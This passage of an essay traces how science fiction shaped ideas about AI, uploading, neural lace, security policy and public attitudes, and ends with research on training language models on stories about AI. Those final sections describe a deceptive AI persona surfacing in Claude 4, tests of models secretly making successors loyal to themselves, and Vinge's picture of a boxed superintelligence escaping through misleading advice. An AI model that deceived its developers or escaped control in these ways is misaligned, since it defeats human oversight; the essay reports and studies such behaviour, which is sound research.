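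The Second Law says a robot must obey orders, but the resolution doesn't explain what this requires of the company that built it, so it is hard to see how a manufacturer could comply. The practical proposals have other sources. Members wanted a register of advanced robots and asked the European Commission to explore compulsory insurance, modelled on car insurance. Their code for engineers uses four principles familiar from medical ethics, including "first, do no harm".

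The European Parliament adopted the resolution by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions, but only as a set of recommendations to the Commission. The EU's AI Act of 2024, which is binding, doesn't mention Asimov.

The resolution also suggested that the most sophisticated robots might eventually become "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter in 2018, and blamed the idea partly on a perception of robots "distorted by Science-Fiction". Science fiction may have influenced some members, but the resolution's argument is about liability. If a robot learns from its own experience and then injures someone, existing rules may not identify a human who should pay. This concern could arise without any influence from science fiction, and insurance could address it.

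### From *True Names* to the singularity

In Vernor Vinge's novella *True Names* (1981), hackers meet in a virtual world that looks like a fantasy kingdom. They hide their legal names, which anyone could use to coerce them. The government identifies one hacker, Mr. Slippery, and forces him to hunt a mysterious figure called the Mailman. He and his friend Erythrina take over computers around the world to fight it, and their minds expand until they can perceive and control much of what happens there. The Mailman turns out to be a security program that government researchers had left running and that slowly grew. At the end of the story, Erythrina, an old woman in real life, is gradually moving her personality into the network so that it will survive her.

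Vinge's novella contains augmentation, a runaway machine and uploading. In an afterword for a later edition, Marvin Minsky focused instead on the spells that hackers use to command programs too complicated for them to follow. He argued that people run their own minds in much the same way, using simple signals to steer processes they don't understand. He was already developing this theory, which he published at length in *The Society of Mind* (1986). The afterword shows that a leading AI researcher had read Vinge closely and found his own view of the mind in the story.

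Vinge soon began to make the argument in nonfiction. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he lists a January 1983 opinion piece in *Omni* as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". Ten years later he presented the full version at a NASA-sponsored symposium. In the copy on Hans Moravec's university site, titled *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), he compares the coming change to "the rise of human life on Earth" and says the creation of entities with greater-than-human intelligence will cause it.

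He describes four ways such entities could arise. Researchers might build a computer that is awake and more intelligent than any human. A large computer network, together with its users, might "wake up". People might become so closely connected to computers that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent. Or biologists might improve the human brain directly. The first three depend largely on better hardware, which had improved at a steady rate for decades. In the abstract, which The Decoder reprints, he expects the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and adds, "Shortly after, the human era will be ended." In the essay, he says he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

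Two of the routes rely on augmentation, which Vinge called intelligence amplification and thought deserved more attention. He pointed out that it was already happening unnoticed, since a person with a good workstation could do better on an intelligence test than the same person without one. It might also be safer, because the superhuman mind would start out as a person with human concerns. Mr. Slippery and Erythrina represent this hope in fiction, although the essay is less optimistic about what such people might do to everyone else.

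Vinge doubted that anyone could prevent the singularity, because each advance in automation brings such a large military or economic advantage that a country that banned it would only let another get there first. He also doubted that people could keep a superhuman machine locked up. He asked readers to imagine being held prisoner by masters who think a million times more slowly. One minute for the masters would be almost two years for the prisoner, long enough to devise helpful advice that happens to lead to escape.

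He also considered Asimov's Laws, citing "Runaround", but his objection differed from the British group's. Even if engineers could build in rules strict enough to work, he argued, the rules would make the machine less capable, and competitors would prefer the unrestricted model. The argument assumes that making a machine safer makes it less capable. That may not always hold, because a machine that reliably does what its owner asks is worth more to the owner than one that doesn't.

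Vinge's own fiction writing influenced the essay. In the 1960s he had written "Bookworm, Run!", about a chimpanzee whose brain is linked to a computer, and he wanted to write a sequel about a human with the same enhancement. As Vinge told it, the editor John W. Campbell replied that nobody could write that story. Vinge later generalised the difficulty in the essay, writing that science fiction writers who tried to follow technology forward had come up against "an opaque wall across the future". Novelists are well placed to notice this because they have to decide what a superhuman character does next.

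The rest of the argument comes from other sources. Vinge quotes Good, and he traces the word "singularity" to a conversation with the mathematician John von Neumann that a colleague recorded in 1958. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), he names Poul Anderson's 1962 story "Kings Who Die" as the earliest he knows about raising intelligence by connecting a brain to a computer.

Vinge's readers went on to ask whether people can forecast anything past the singularity. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), in an email discussion with Vinge and Yudkowsky, considered the analogy that posthumans will be to humans as humans are to insects. If the analogy is right, such forecasting is hopeless. But an author's failure to write a convincing superhuman character is weak evidence for the analogy, because people can predict that a chess program will beat them without being able to predict its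 moves.

### Uploading in nonfiction

Minds stored in machines appeared in stories before anyone had a technical plan for making them, and Pohl's Heechee novels followed earlier fiction of this kind. In 1979, Moravec published an early essay on machine intelligence in *Analog*, a science fiction magazine that also printed factual articles. His choice of magazine shows that he expected science fiction readers to be interested, but it isn't evidence of where his ideas came from.

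In Moravec's *Mind Children*, a robot surgeon replaces a patient's brain with a simulation, layer by layer, while the patient stays awake. Before the surgeon removes each layer, the patient can press a button to switch between the living tissue and its simulation and compare them. If the patient can never detect a difference, Moravec can ask critics at which layer they think the person died. Someone who thinks a person is a living body can answer that people don't always notice what is happening to them, especially when a machine is replacing the parts of the brain they would notice with.

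Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom took a more practical approach in *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), which grew out of a workshop in Oxford. It gives a very wide range of estimates for the computing power a simulation would need. It treats missing knowledge about neurons as a research task, where a story might explore how a character feels about it.

In *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), Sandberg and Bostrom tentatively trace the idea of mind uploading to *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), an essay about the distant future by the scientist J. D. Bernal. Arthur C. Clarke admired the same essay, and in his novel *The City and the Stars* (1956) a computer stores the city's inhabitants between lives. Bernal's essay is at least as likely a source for the roadmap as Clarke's novel, so the fact that the novel came out fifty years before the roadmap doesn't show that fiction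 supplied the concept.

Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) is the most detailed attempt to work out what uploaded minds, or "ems" (short for "emulations"), would do. Hanson acknowledges that novelists had written about emulations for decades and cites some of them, but he bases his forecast on standard economics and other established fields. He contrasts it with fiction, which has to provide heroes and a plot.

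His best-known conclusion is that wages would fall close to the cost of running an em. If running one costs $1 an hour and employers will pay $20 for its work, someone can profit by copying a good worker, and can keep making copies until there are so many that the wage falls close to $1. This requires only one skilled person willing to be copied on those terms. If nobody is willing, or if a government limits copying, wages can stay higher.

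In Pohl's novels, Broadhead has no job, and his speed isolates him from the living. A typical em in Hanson's forecast runs about a thousand times faster than a person, but it works among others running at the same speed. Hanson puts ems in workplaces because he is asking what employers would pay for, and few novels are about the price of labour. Pohl wanted to write about a man who misses people, so he gave Broadhead the opposite social life.

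### Neural lace

Companies are now trying to build a neural lace, a device whose name comes from Iain M. Banks's Culture novels. In the novels, a neural lace is a fine mesh that grows into the brain and stays there. It lets its owner communicate silently with machines, and it can record the owner's mind so that the Culture can restore the person after death.

In 2015 Charles Lieber's group at Harvard reported an electronic mesh so flexible that they could inject it into the brains of mice with a syringe, and journalists called it a neural lace. Musk used the term in public the following year. He argued that people would fall hopelessly behind AI unless they could merge with it, and that the important step was to create a neural lace. He helped found Neuralink later that year.

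There is good evidence that Musk took the term "neural lace" from Iain M. Banks's novels, since it is an unusual coinage and Musk is a declared admirer of the books. The evidence that the novels influenced Neuralink's device is much weaker. Neuralink's 2019 technical paper describes flexible threads carrying up to 3,072 electrodes, and a surgical robot that inserts six threads a minute. Scientists at the University of California had developed a similar "sewing machine" for placing electrodes, and some of them joined the company. They had to work out how to insert soft wires into moving tissue without damaging blood vessels, and Banks's novels don't help with that because the lace in them grows in place.

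The first patients have used Neuralink's implant to move a cursor by thinking, which is far from recording a mind. Banks's novels probably affected how Musk explained the company's purpose more than what its engineers did. The explanation could still matter a great deal because it helps attract staff and money, but no document shows how much of either came because of the novels.

### *WarGames* and the computer security directive

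In the film *WarGames* (1983), a teenager looking for new video games connects by telephone to a military computer. He starts what he thinks is a game, and the computer nearly begins a nuclear war.

MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie 'WarGames' Inspired Ronald Reagan's Cybersecurity* collects what several participants remember. Lawrence Lasker, one of the screenwriters, had known the Reagans since childhood and arranged for them to see the film. They watched it at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. Four days later, at a White House meeting, Reagan described the plot at length and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like that could happen. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan, Vessey came back a week later and said, "Mr. President, the problem is much worse than you think."

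Kaplan says the question set off the memos and meetings that led, fifteen months later, to a presidential directive, NSDD-145. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* calls the film one of the best examples of science fiction directly influencing policy.

The White House directive *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984) does not mention the film *WarGames*. It sets up a committee, makes the director of the National Security Agency responsible for the security of government systems, and replaces a Carter administration directive.

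The CIA's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983) contains a draft from the previous September, with a cover note. The note describes the work as a revision of the 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. A small group had first met on 29 August and received a text prepared by the National Security Agency. The note doesn't mention *WarGames* or the president's question either.

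The dates fit Kaplan's account, since the group met less than twelve weeks after Reagan asked his question, although an agency that wanted more authority over computers might have proposed this revision without any film. According to the CIA's note, adding "automated information systems" to the draft also significantly changed its scope. The 1977 directive dealt with telecommunications, so the new part was about computers, the subject Reagan had raised. Most likely, the film drew Reagan's attention to a problem that officials were already equipped to address. It probably affected the timing of the revision and perhaps its scope.

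The knowledge in the film came from specialists. While researching the script, Lasker consulted Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation who had been warning the Defense Department about intruders for years. Ware told him that officers left a way into supposedly isolated systems so that they could work from home at weekends. The department had done little about Ware's warnings before the film brought his concerns to Reagan.

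Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer, told MEL that congressional committees watched clips from WarGames while considering the first federal laws against hacking. A 1984 House report on the legislation called the film's portrayal of automatic dialling realistic. Congress also had a real case to consider. In the summer of 1983, the FBI had identified a group of young people from Milwaukee who had broken into dozens of computers, including one at Los Alamos. Congress might still have acted without the film.

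The film may also have drawn attention to the wrong threat. *Computer and Communications Security and Privacy* (1984), a report by the House Subcommittee on Transportation, Aviation and Materials, found that the media consistently focused on hackers and other outsiders, while the greatest threat remained people with authorised access.

*WarGames* also depicts a second danger, a computer that controls nuclear weapons and can't tell a game from a war. Lasker recalls that General James Hartinger, who commanded the base the film-makers visited, liked the message that humans should stay in the loop. The directive is about protecting computers from people and does not yet address the danger from computers themselves.

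### *Mission: Impossible* at Camp David

Forty years later President Joe Biden also watched a film about a dangerous computer at Camp David, *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023). Its villain is a rogue AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine and kills its crew in the opening minutes. On 30 October 2023 Biden signed an executive order on AI that required leading developers to share safety test results with the government.

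Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, had watched the film with Biden. Reed told the Associated Press that if Biden wasn't worried about AI before the film, he "saw plenty more to worry about" in it (AP report in Fortune, 2023). Two days later, Fortune (2023) wrote in its own article that the Entity had "helped inspire" Biden to sign the order.

Reed didn't go that far, and his joke works only if Biden was already worried. Biden had also met scientists who showed him how AI could model extreme weather and explain the origins of the universe. On 21 July, nine days after the film opened in American cinemas, the White House announced voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies and said it was already preparing an executive order. The film may have made Biden more eager to sign the order, but it didn't prompt his staff to start work on it.

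## What surveys and experiments show about audiences

Aides to Reagan and Biden recalled what each president said after watching a film. Nobody records the reactions of the millions of other people who have watched films about machines turning on their makers, so researchers have to rely on surveys and experiments.

In a 2016 CBS News survey cited in *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020), only 19% of respondents had seen none of several films about AI, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. Researchers therefore can't easily find a comparison group that hasn't been exposed to such films.

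### Eight hopes and fears

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who study stories about AI at Cambridge, sorted English-language stories about intelligent machines into four hopes, each paired with a fear. The hope that machines will do our work, for example, goes with the fear that nobody will need us. For *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal turned these hopes and fears into eight short claims, put them to an online panel of 1,078 people, and weighted the answers to match the UK population.

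The 85% of respondents who had heard of AI were asked whether they had come across each claim in the media or in conversation, how they felt about it and how likely they thought it was to come true. They answered the last two questions on ten-point scales, and the percentages below count only answers in the three points at the relevant end.

| Claim about AI | Had heard it | Excited | Concerned | Thought it likely |
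|---|---|---|---|---|
| It might make daily life easier by doing more tasks | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% |
| It might improve medicine so much that we could live forever | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% |
| It might become the perfect friend | 16% | 11% | 30% | 18% |
| It might strengthen our military with smarter weapons | 30% | 17% | 34% | 42% |
| It might make us over-reliant and replace people in jobs and relationships | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% |
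| It might enhance our bodies until we are more machine than human | 13% | 8% | 38% | 12% |
| We might come to prefer its company to that of people | 20% | 8% | 51% | 18% |
| Computers might become more powerful than us | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% |

Concern outweighed excitement for six of the eight claims, including two that the researchers had written as hopes, the perfect friend and the smarter weapons. Augmentation, the subject of Scalzi's novels, was the least familiar idea. The claim about living forever mentions only medicine, so the answers don't measure attitudes to uploading. The researchers acknowledge that combining work and personal relationships in the claim about over-reliance was an oversight, so nobody can tell how much of that 51% is worry about jobs.

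The survey is weaker evidence about fiction's influence than its subject suggests, because a respondent who had heard that computers might become more powerful than people could have got the idea from *The Terminator*, a newspaper or a friend. The most direct evidence comes from the 622 people who described AI in their own words. A quarter of them mentioned robots, but only 14 people, about 2%, mentioned fiction. Every specific work they named was a film or television series. Six named *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, whose title is the phrase they had been asked to explain, and two named *The Terminator*. Fiction could have influenced many more than 2% of respondents, since people can absorb a picture from a film without naming it, but the survey can't measure this.

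Men were more likely than women to have heard that computers might become more powerful than humans (48% against 39%). Cave and colleagues suggested that this is because science fiction has mostly been aimed at adolescent boys. People with lower incomes and less education were less likely to have heard the idea, which surprised Cave and colleagues because tabloids often illustrate AI news with a picture of the Terminator. The team recommended interviewing the public about where their ideas came from, as Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard had done with AI researchers.

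These answers also predate ChatGPT. At the time, most people knew of a machine that listens whenever we need it only from stories, if at all, and many of them have since used one.

### What Americans picture

Nader, Toprac and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin surveyed 1,222 Americans about AI and entertainment in the spring of 2020, using quotas for age, education and gender (*Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, 2022). When asked which images of AI came to mind, 647 people chose helpful robots and 527 chose killer robots. But only 228 (19%) thought AI could take over the world, while 624 thought it could replace human jobs. About 49% were optimistic about AI's future and 20% were pessimistic.

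The American respondents seem more optimistic than the British ones, but the two surveys used different questions. Someone can be optimistic about AI in general and still be concerned when asked about computers more powerful than people.

Nader and colleagues compared people who said they got information about AI from entertainment with people who didn't. The two groups were equally likely to believe that AI could take over the world. Those who relied on entertainment were more likely to think AI could replace jobs or spy on people, but the same was true of those who relied on the news.

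The perceived realism of the films made more difference. Among respondents who took a side on both questions, 42% of those who found entertainment realistic could imagine an affectionate relationship with an AI, compared with 15% of those who found it unrealistic. The researchers describe the first group as nearly four times more likely to imagine this, but that figure is an odds ratio. The first percentage is a little under three times the second.

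The groups differed much less on whether AI could take over the world. Of those who found entertainment realistic, 24% thought it could, compared with 19% of those who didn't. Nader and colleagues report this relationship as statistically significant, but if only these two groups are compared, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five. Those who found entertainment realistic were also more optimistic about AI.

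Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* overstates this survey's findings when it cites them as showing that entertainment "strongly shapes" perceptions of AI. Where people got their information barely mattered, and the link with realism could easily reflect people's existing views of AI, since someone who already thinks she could love a machine is likely to find *Her* realistic.

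### Support for uploading

In February 2024, Brewer and Cuddy asked 1,015 American adults how often they watched science fiction films or television, and whether they supported developing technology to upload human minds. Their paper, *Who thinks we'll be uploading minds on terraformed planets?*, also covers support for developing technology for terraforming, which means making another planet habitable.

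People who watched more science fiction were more supportive of mind uploading. The viewing scale had four levels, from less than a few times a month to nearly every day, and each level up was associated with about 0.3 points more support on a scale from 0 to 4. Nearly daily viewers would therefore score about 0.9 points higher than people who rarely watched, if the two groups were alike in the other ways the researchers measured. That is a fair-sized gap, since average support was 1.7. But frequent viewers were not significantly more likely to expect that anyone would develop the technology.

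Brewer and Cuddy found that watching science fiction predicted support for mind uploading, which is surprising if one assumes that grim stories make people fearful. They suggest that even a menacing story can make a technology vivid enough to seem worth having. They mention a *Black Mirror* episode in which a man keeps uploaded minds imprisoned as servants, much as Dorchin does in Pohl's "The Tunnel under the World". Following science news predicted support for uploading more strongly than watching science fiction did. In earlier surveys they review, watching science fiction was associated with support for AI and gene editing but with reservations about robots.

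### Which came first

Keen viewers may have chosen science fiction because of opinions they already held, or something else may have affected both their opinions and their viewing.

Age is an obvious possible confounder. Suppose 60 of 100 people under forty watch a lot of science fiction, but only 20 of 100 people over forty do. Suppose also that 20% of the younger group and 50% of the older group fear AI, however much they watch. Then 22 of the 80 frequent viewers fear AI, about 28%, compared with 48 of the 120 others, or 40%. Anyone who looked only at these totals might conclude that science fiction reduces fear of AI.

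Researchers can deal with this by comparing people of the same age, and Brewer and Cuddy adjusted for age, gender, education, income, interest in science news and several other things. They also doubt that many people feel strongly enough about uploading for it to affect what they watch, which seems right. But a general taste for strange ideas could lead someone both to watch *Black Mirror* and to like the thought of living in a computer, and nobody could adjust for that taste because it wasn't measured.

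### "Killer robots"

Random assignment avoids this problem. Activists who want a treaty against autonomous weapons, which can attack without a human deciding on each attack, call them "killer robots". Their opponents accuse them of drawing on fears that come from films. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this accusation on a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and summarised the results on the politics site Good Authority.

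Young and Carpenter gave everyone in their sample a list of popular films and series, some with killer robots in them, and asked which ones they had seen. Half the sample, chosen at random, answered this before giving their opinion of autonomous weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and the other half answered it afterwards. Young and Carpenter also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" changed people's opinions.

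Neither the label nor the reminder significantly affected the sample as a whole. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the most devoted fans were more opposed still if they had answered the film questions first. Young and Carpenter call the effect among fans strong, but they give no figure for it in their summary.

Only the order of the questions was random, so the fans' greater opposition is another correlation. The reminder's effect on fans is better evidence, but it comes from a small group. If, hypothetically, 100 of the 1,000 respondents were devoted fans, each half would have included about 50, and chance alone would fairly often produce a gap of ten percentage points between the two groups of fans.

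Films may have shaped people's attitudes even though the experiment found no overall effect, because it tested only whether reminding people of films changes their answers. Most of the sample, including the people who received no reminder, had probably seen killer robots on screen long before. If those films had made everyone a little warier, the two halves would still have given the same answers.

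Carpenter found in an earlier survey that support for a campaign to ban autonomous weapons was the same whether or not its name included "killer robots", which counts against the claim that activists are frightening people with the phrase. The political scientist Michael Horowitz replied in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that context does change opinions, because support for the weapons rises when researchers present them as more necessary. People apparently respond more to a reason for having the weapons than to a name that recalls a film. For *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence*, Bode and colleagues (2024) surveyed people in France, India, Japan and the United States and found that they knew little about the weapons but mostly wanted them regulated.

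### Frames and campaign messages

In a University of Delaware thesis, Obozintsev tested different ways of framing AI, including as a Pandora's box that people might regret opening. The framing had some effect on positive emotions but no discernible effect on opinions about AI. When participants described AI in their own words, though, they often drew on the threatening computers and killer robots of popular entertainment. This fits the idea of a default picture that people may use to describe AI, even if it doesn't determine what they want done about it.

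*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 people and found a similar result. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, while messages about existential risk, the danger that AI might wipe out humanity, did worst in every demographic group. The paper suggests, among other explanations, that people avoid thinking about death and can't easily picture themselves in the scenario.

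If decades of films had primed the public to act on the danger shown in *The Terminator*, messages about extinction should have persuaded people easily. Perhaps the films instead made extinction sound like a film plot. The researchers tested messages, not stories, so their results can't show which effect, if either, the films had.

### A short story before meeting a robot

In *Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots* (2015), Mara and Appel tested whether a science fiction story could reduce the uncanny valley effect, the eerie feeling that people often get from a robot that looks almost human. The 75 participants met Telenoid, a pale, remote-controlled robot with a human face and stumps for arms. Beforehand, some read a short story about the robot, some read a leaflet with facts about it and the rest read nothing.

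People who read the story found Telenoid less eerie and more appealing than either of the other groups did, according to OnFiction (2015), a blog on the psychology of fiction. The leaflet also told people what the robot was for, so the story probably did more than provide that information. Mara and Appel think a story gives the strange object a meaning, which a list of facts doesn't.

The experiment had 75 people in three groups of about 25, so it could reliably detect only a large difference, around four-fifths of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much individuals vary). When small experiments do find an effect, their estimates also tend to be too large, because a modest effect reaches statistical significance only when chance has inflated it. The result needs to be repeated in a larger experiment before anyone relies on it.

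Even if the finding holds, it concerns a first impression of a harmless robot. Someone who finds Telenoid charming could still think advanced AI is dangerous, and a story that made a risky machine seem friendly would not help its readers.

### Telling people what a chatbot wants

In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn, Liu, Finn and colleagues (2023) tested expectations of a machine much like Broadhead's therapist. They asked 310 people to talk to a mental health chatbot for about half an hour and decide whether they would recommend it to a friend. The researchers told one group that the program cared about its users, another that it had no motives, and a third that it was manipulative. Whatever they had been told, half of each group talked to GPT-3, an early large language model, and the other half to a version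 of ELIZA, the 1960s program.

MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* reports that 88% of people told their chatbot was caring believed it, compared with 79% of those told it had no motives and only 44% of those told it was manipulative. People in the "caring" group also rated their chatbot's advice more highly.

With roughly 100 people in each group, the gap between 88% and 44% is far too large to be chance. It is also hard to reconcile with the idea that everybody pictures the Terminator by default, since people rejected the sinister description most often. Participants may have judged by the chatbot in front of them, which was there to help and did nothing alarming. Every group was told something about the program's motives, so the experiment can't show what people would have assumed unprompted.

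People who thought the program cared also wrote to it more warmly, it answered more warmly, and the effect grew as they talked. The opposite happened with people who thought it was manipulative. Scientific American reports that this happened with GPT-3 but not with ELIZA, which makes sense because a language model adapts its reply to the user's tone, while ELIZA follows fixed rules.

Scientific American inferred that stories teaching people to fear AI may help to produce the AI they fear. But participants in the experiment heard a statement about the particular program they were about to use, from researchers who seemed to be in a position to know. They did not read or watch any fiction. A viewer of *2001* has no such reason to think that the chatbot on her phone shares HAL's motives. To support the inference, someone would have to show that a story creates the expectation, and that the expectation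 survives months of using a chatbot that behaves well.

### Getting lost in a story

Psychologists theorize that a story can persuade people who know it is invented by absorbing them, an experience they call narrative transportation. Melanie Green and Timothy Brock tested its effects in 2000 with short narratives, including one in which a psychiatric patient kills a little girl in a shopping mall. Afterwards, readers circled any passage that seemed false to them. Those who had been more absorbed circled fewer passages, and their beliefs about topics such as the supervision of psychiatric patients agreed more closely with the story.

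The proposed explanation is that absorbed readers argue back less. Readers can look for the weak step in an essay claiming that machines will turn on us, but they are less likely to do so in a story when they are anxious to know whether the astronaut will get back into the ship. Labelling the story as fiction doesn't seem to help much, since studies have found little evidence that people are less absorbed by a story they believe is invented.

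Green and Brock's main finding about absorption has the same weakness as the surveys. Researchers can assign stories at random, but they can't easily control how absorbed each reader becomes. People who already believe that psychiatric patients are dangerous may become absorbed more easily in a story that fits that belief.

Later studies have partly supported the theory. Brewer and Cuddy, reviewing them, note that absorption in television programmes sometimes predicts attitudes that fit the genre and sometimes doesn't. In their own survey, viewers who felt more immersed in science fiction were slightly more likely to expect that people would develop mind uploading, but no more likely to support it. Their measure gave people who rarely watched science fiction a zero for immersion, which makes it hard to separate immersion from watching more of it.

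The theory has had some success with political stories. Jones and Paris (2018) argue in *It's the End of the World and They Know It* that fiction deserves more attention from political scientists, partly because it discourages counter-arguing. In their experiments, dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action but didn't reduce their trust in government. A story can apparently change one attitude without changing a related one, so a finding about radical political action can't be assumed to apply to attitudes about AI.

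None of the AI experiments shows a lasting effect. Young and Carpenter's respondents answered everything in one questionnaire, and Mara and Appel's readers met the robot straight after the story. Pataranutaporn and colleagues said they wanted to run a longer study. These experiments can establish at most a change lasting minutes or hours, whereas people who worry about the influence of fiction are usually concerned with ideas that people pick up in adolescence and keep for decades.

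### Screens, pages and the three series

Nearly all the evidence about AI concerns film, television and video games. Nader and colleagues limited their study to these media because they now dominate public entertainment. Brewer and Cuddy asked about films and television, as did Young and Carpenter. Mara and Appel used a short written story, but none of these studies tested a novel.

A novel could influence its audience more or less than a film does. It takes many hours to read, so readers have more time to become absorbed and also more time to object. A film has to make its AI visible or audible, which may be one reason 37% of the Americans in Nader and colleagues' survey answered "robot" or something similar when asked to describe AI in a word. A novelist can describe events from inside a mind. Perry's unbroken account of his transfer in *Old Man's War* would be hard to film, because a camera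 would show only two bodies and a doctor.

No researcher appears to have tested readers of Pohl, Scalzi or MacLeod, and a general survey would be a poor way to do it because it would reach too few of them. If one adult in 200 had read *Old Man's War*, which is probably an overestimate, a sample of 1,200 would include about six of its readers.

An experiment would be more practical. Researchers could give some people the transfer scene as Scalzi wrote it and others a version in which Perry sleeps through it, then ask both groups whether Perry survived and whether they would accept the procedure themselves. If many more readers of the original answered yes, this would show that uninterrupted first-person narration can change what people believe about personal identity, at least briefly. Researchers could ask again a year later to see whether the change lasted.

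## What happens when language models are trained on stories about AI

Researchers can choose the text that a language model learns from, so they can test whether stories about dangerous machines help to make real machines dangerous. These experiments can't show how fiction affects people. A comparable study of people would have to assign children their reading at random and see how they turn out, which nobody can do.

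### Self-fulfilling misalignment

Companies usually build a chatbot in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text. In post-training, the company teaches it to hold conversations, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. After pretraining alone, a model can continue almost any document. If the document begins with someone about to switch off an AI, the model will tend to continue it the way similar documents in its training data do, and in many of those the AI resists.

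The hypothesis of self-fulfilling misalignment is that some of this tendency survives post-training, so that text about misaligned AI makes real systems more misaligned. Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, set it out in an essay in March 2025. The text he had in mind includes not only fiction but also technical papers and online arguments about how AI might deceive its developers.

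Training a model on plain descriptions of an AI can change what the model does. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and "Latent AI makes Pangolin". When they told the model that it was Latent's AI, it replied in German.

Text about AI also seems to have affected a commercial model, though the text was research and not fiction. During training, Anthropic's Claude 4 sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from the company's earlier experiments. Anthropic thought this had probably happened because published transcripts of those experiments were in the training data, and it needed extra measures to get rid of the behaviour.

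Turner told Transformer that the misbehaviour of current systems is a suspiciously good match for what people had predicted online. The predictions may have been right, researchers may be finding only what they look for, or the predictions may have helped to cause the behaviour. The resemblance alone doesn't show which explanation is correct, and the same is true when a novel resembles a later technical report. Turner thought that predictions probably do help to cause such behaviour, but called the problem "pretty hypothetical".

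### Four versions of one model

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) describe *Alignment Pretraining* as the first controlled study of the hypothesis. They compared small language models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns), whose training data contained different text about AI.

The first model learned from about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers filtered out most text about AI, including passages about sinister fictional machines such as HAL 9000. The filter removed about 9% of the text, which they replaced with more of the remaining text. The third model learned from the ordinary text plus documents in which AIs take misaligned actions, and the fourth from the ordinary text plus documents in which AIs behave well. The added documents made up about 1% of the total in each case. Other language models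 wrote them in many styles, including research papers, news articles, science fiction passages and film plots.

The researchers tested the models with 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and two possible actions. In one question, the model must design its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions based on texts about AI safety, including the scenario *AI 2027*. For the 2,671 questions drawn from articles and similar sources, the added documents described AIs facing much the same choice. The other 1,503 questions came from textbooks. The researchers did not use these questions when generating the documents, so that they could test whether any effect carried over to new situations.

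The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. The models in the last two rows were trained on the added documents only at the very end of pretraining.

| Text about AI in training | Article questions | Held-out questions | Article questions after post-training | Held-out questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| Filtered out | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
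| Misaligned examples added throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Aligned examples added throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |
| Misaligned examples added at the end | 74% | 68% | 46% | 39% |
| Aligned examples added at the end | 1% | 1% | 15% | 13% |

The drop from 45% to 31% is the most direct evidence for Turner's hypothesis, because it comes from removing text that was already on the web. But the filter removed fiction, journalism and safety research all at once, along with harmless and favourable text about AI, so the drop can't show which kind of text mattered.

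Adding misaligned examples throughout training raised the rate of misaligned answers from 45% to 51% on the article questions and had no effect on the held-out ones. The rise is hard to interpret because the researchers asked each question with its two answers in both orders, so a model that always picked the first answer would score 50%. The third model may therefore have lost a slight preference for good behaviour without gaining one for bad behaviour.

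The 74% in the fifth row is a much clearer effect, and most of it carried over to the held-out questions. But that model's misaligned examples were concentrated in one block, whereas science fiction is scattered through the web text that a model learns from.

Aligned examples had by far the larger effect when added throughout training, and Tice and colleagues conclude that developers would gain more by adding good examples than by removing bad ones. Some of the improvement probably came from training on situations similar to those in the test. For each article question, about 2,800 documents showed an AI in a similar situation making the right choice, often with its reasons. The held-out result shows that the model hadn't merely memorised answers, but the held-out questions cover the same broad dangers, such as deception and the pursuit of power.

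### The result that runs the wrong way

The researchers then gave every model the same post-training. Afterward the third model, which had been the worst of the original four, made misaligned choices 27% of the time, less often than the ordinary model (35%) and the filtered one (31%). The order was the same on the held-out questions. This suggests that bad examples don't simply make a model bad.

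Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training can correct bad behaviour more easily if the model was trained on many examples of it early on. They point to similar findings about toxic text, but they didn't test this explanation. If it is right, a model trained on many stories about murderous computers might be easier to make safe.

But the effect depends on timing. When the misaligned examples came at the end of pretraining, the model was still worse than the ordinary one after post-training, at 46%. So a developer can't tell from these results whether to leave grim stories about AI in the training data.

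Post-training also narrowed the gap between the ordinary and filtered models on the article questions from 14 percentage points to 4, though the gap was closer to 10 when the researchers told the models that they were AI assistants. The researchers also tested OLMo 3, an unaltered open model of about the same size. It made misaligned choices 15% of the time, close to the 13% for the model with aligned examples throughout. OLMo 3 differs from the other models in too many ways for a fair comparison, but its score suggests that a developer can get much of the benefit without adding such examples.

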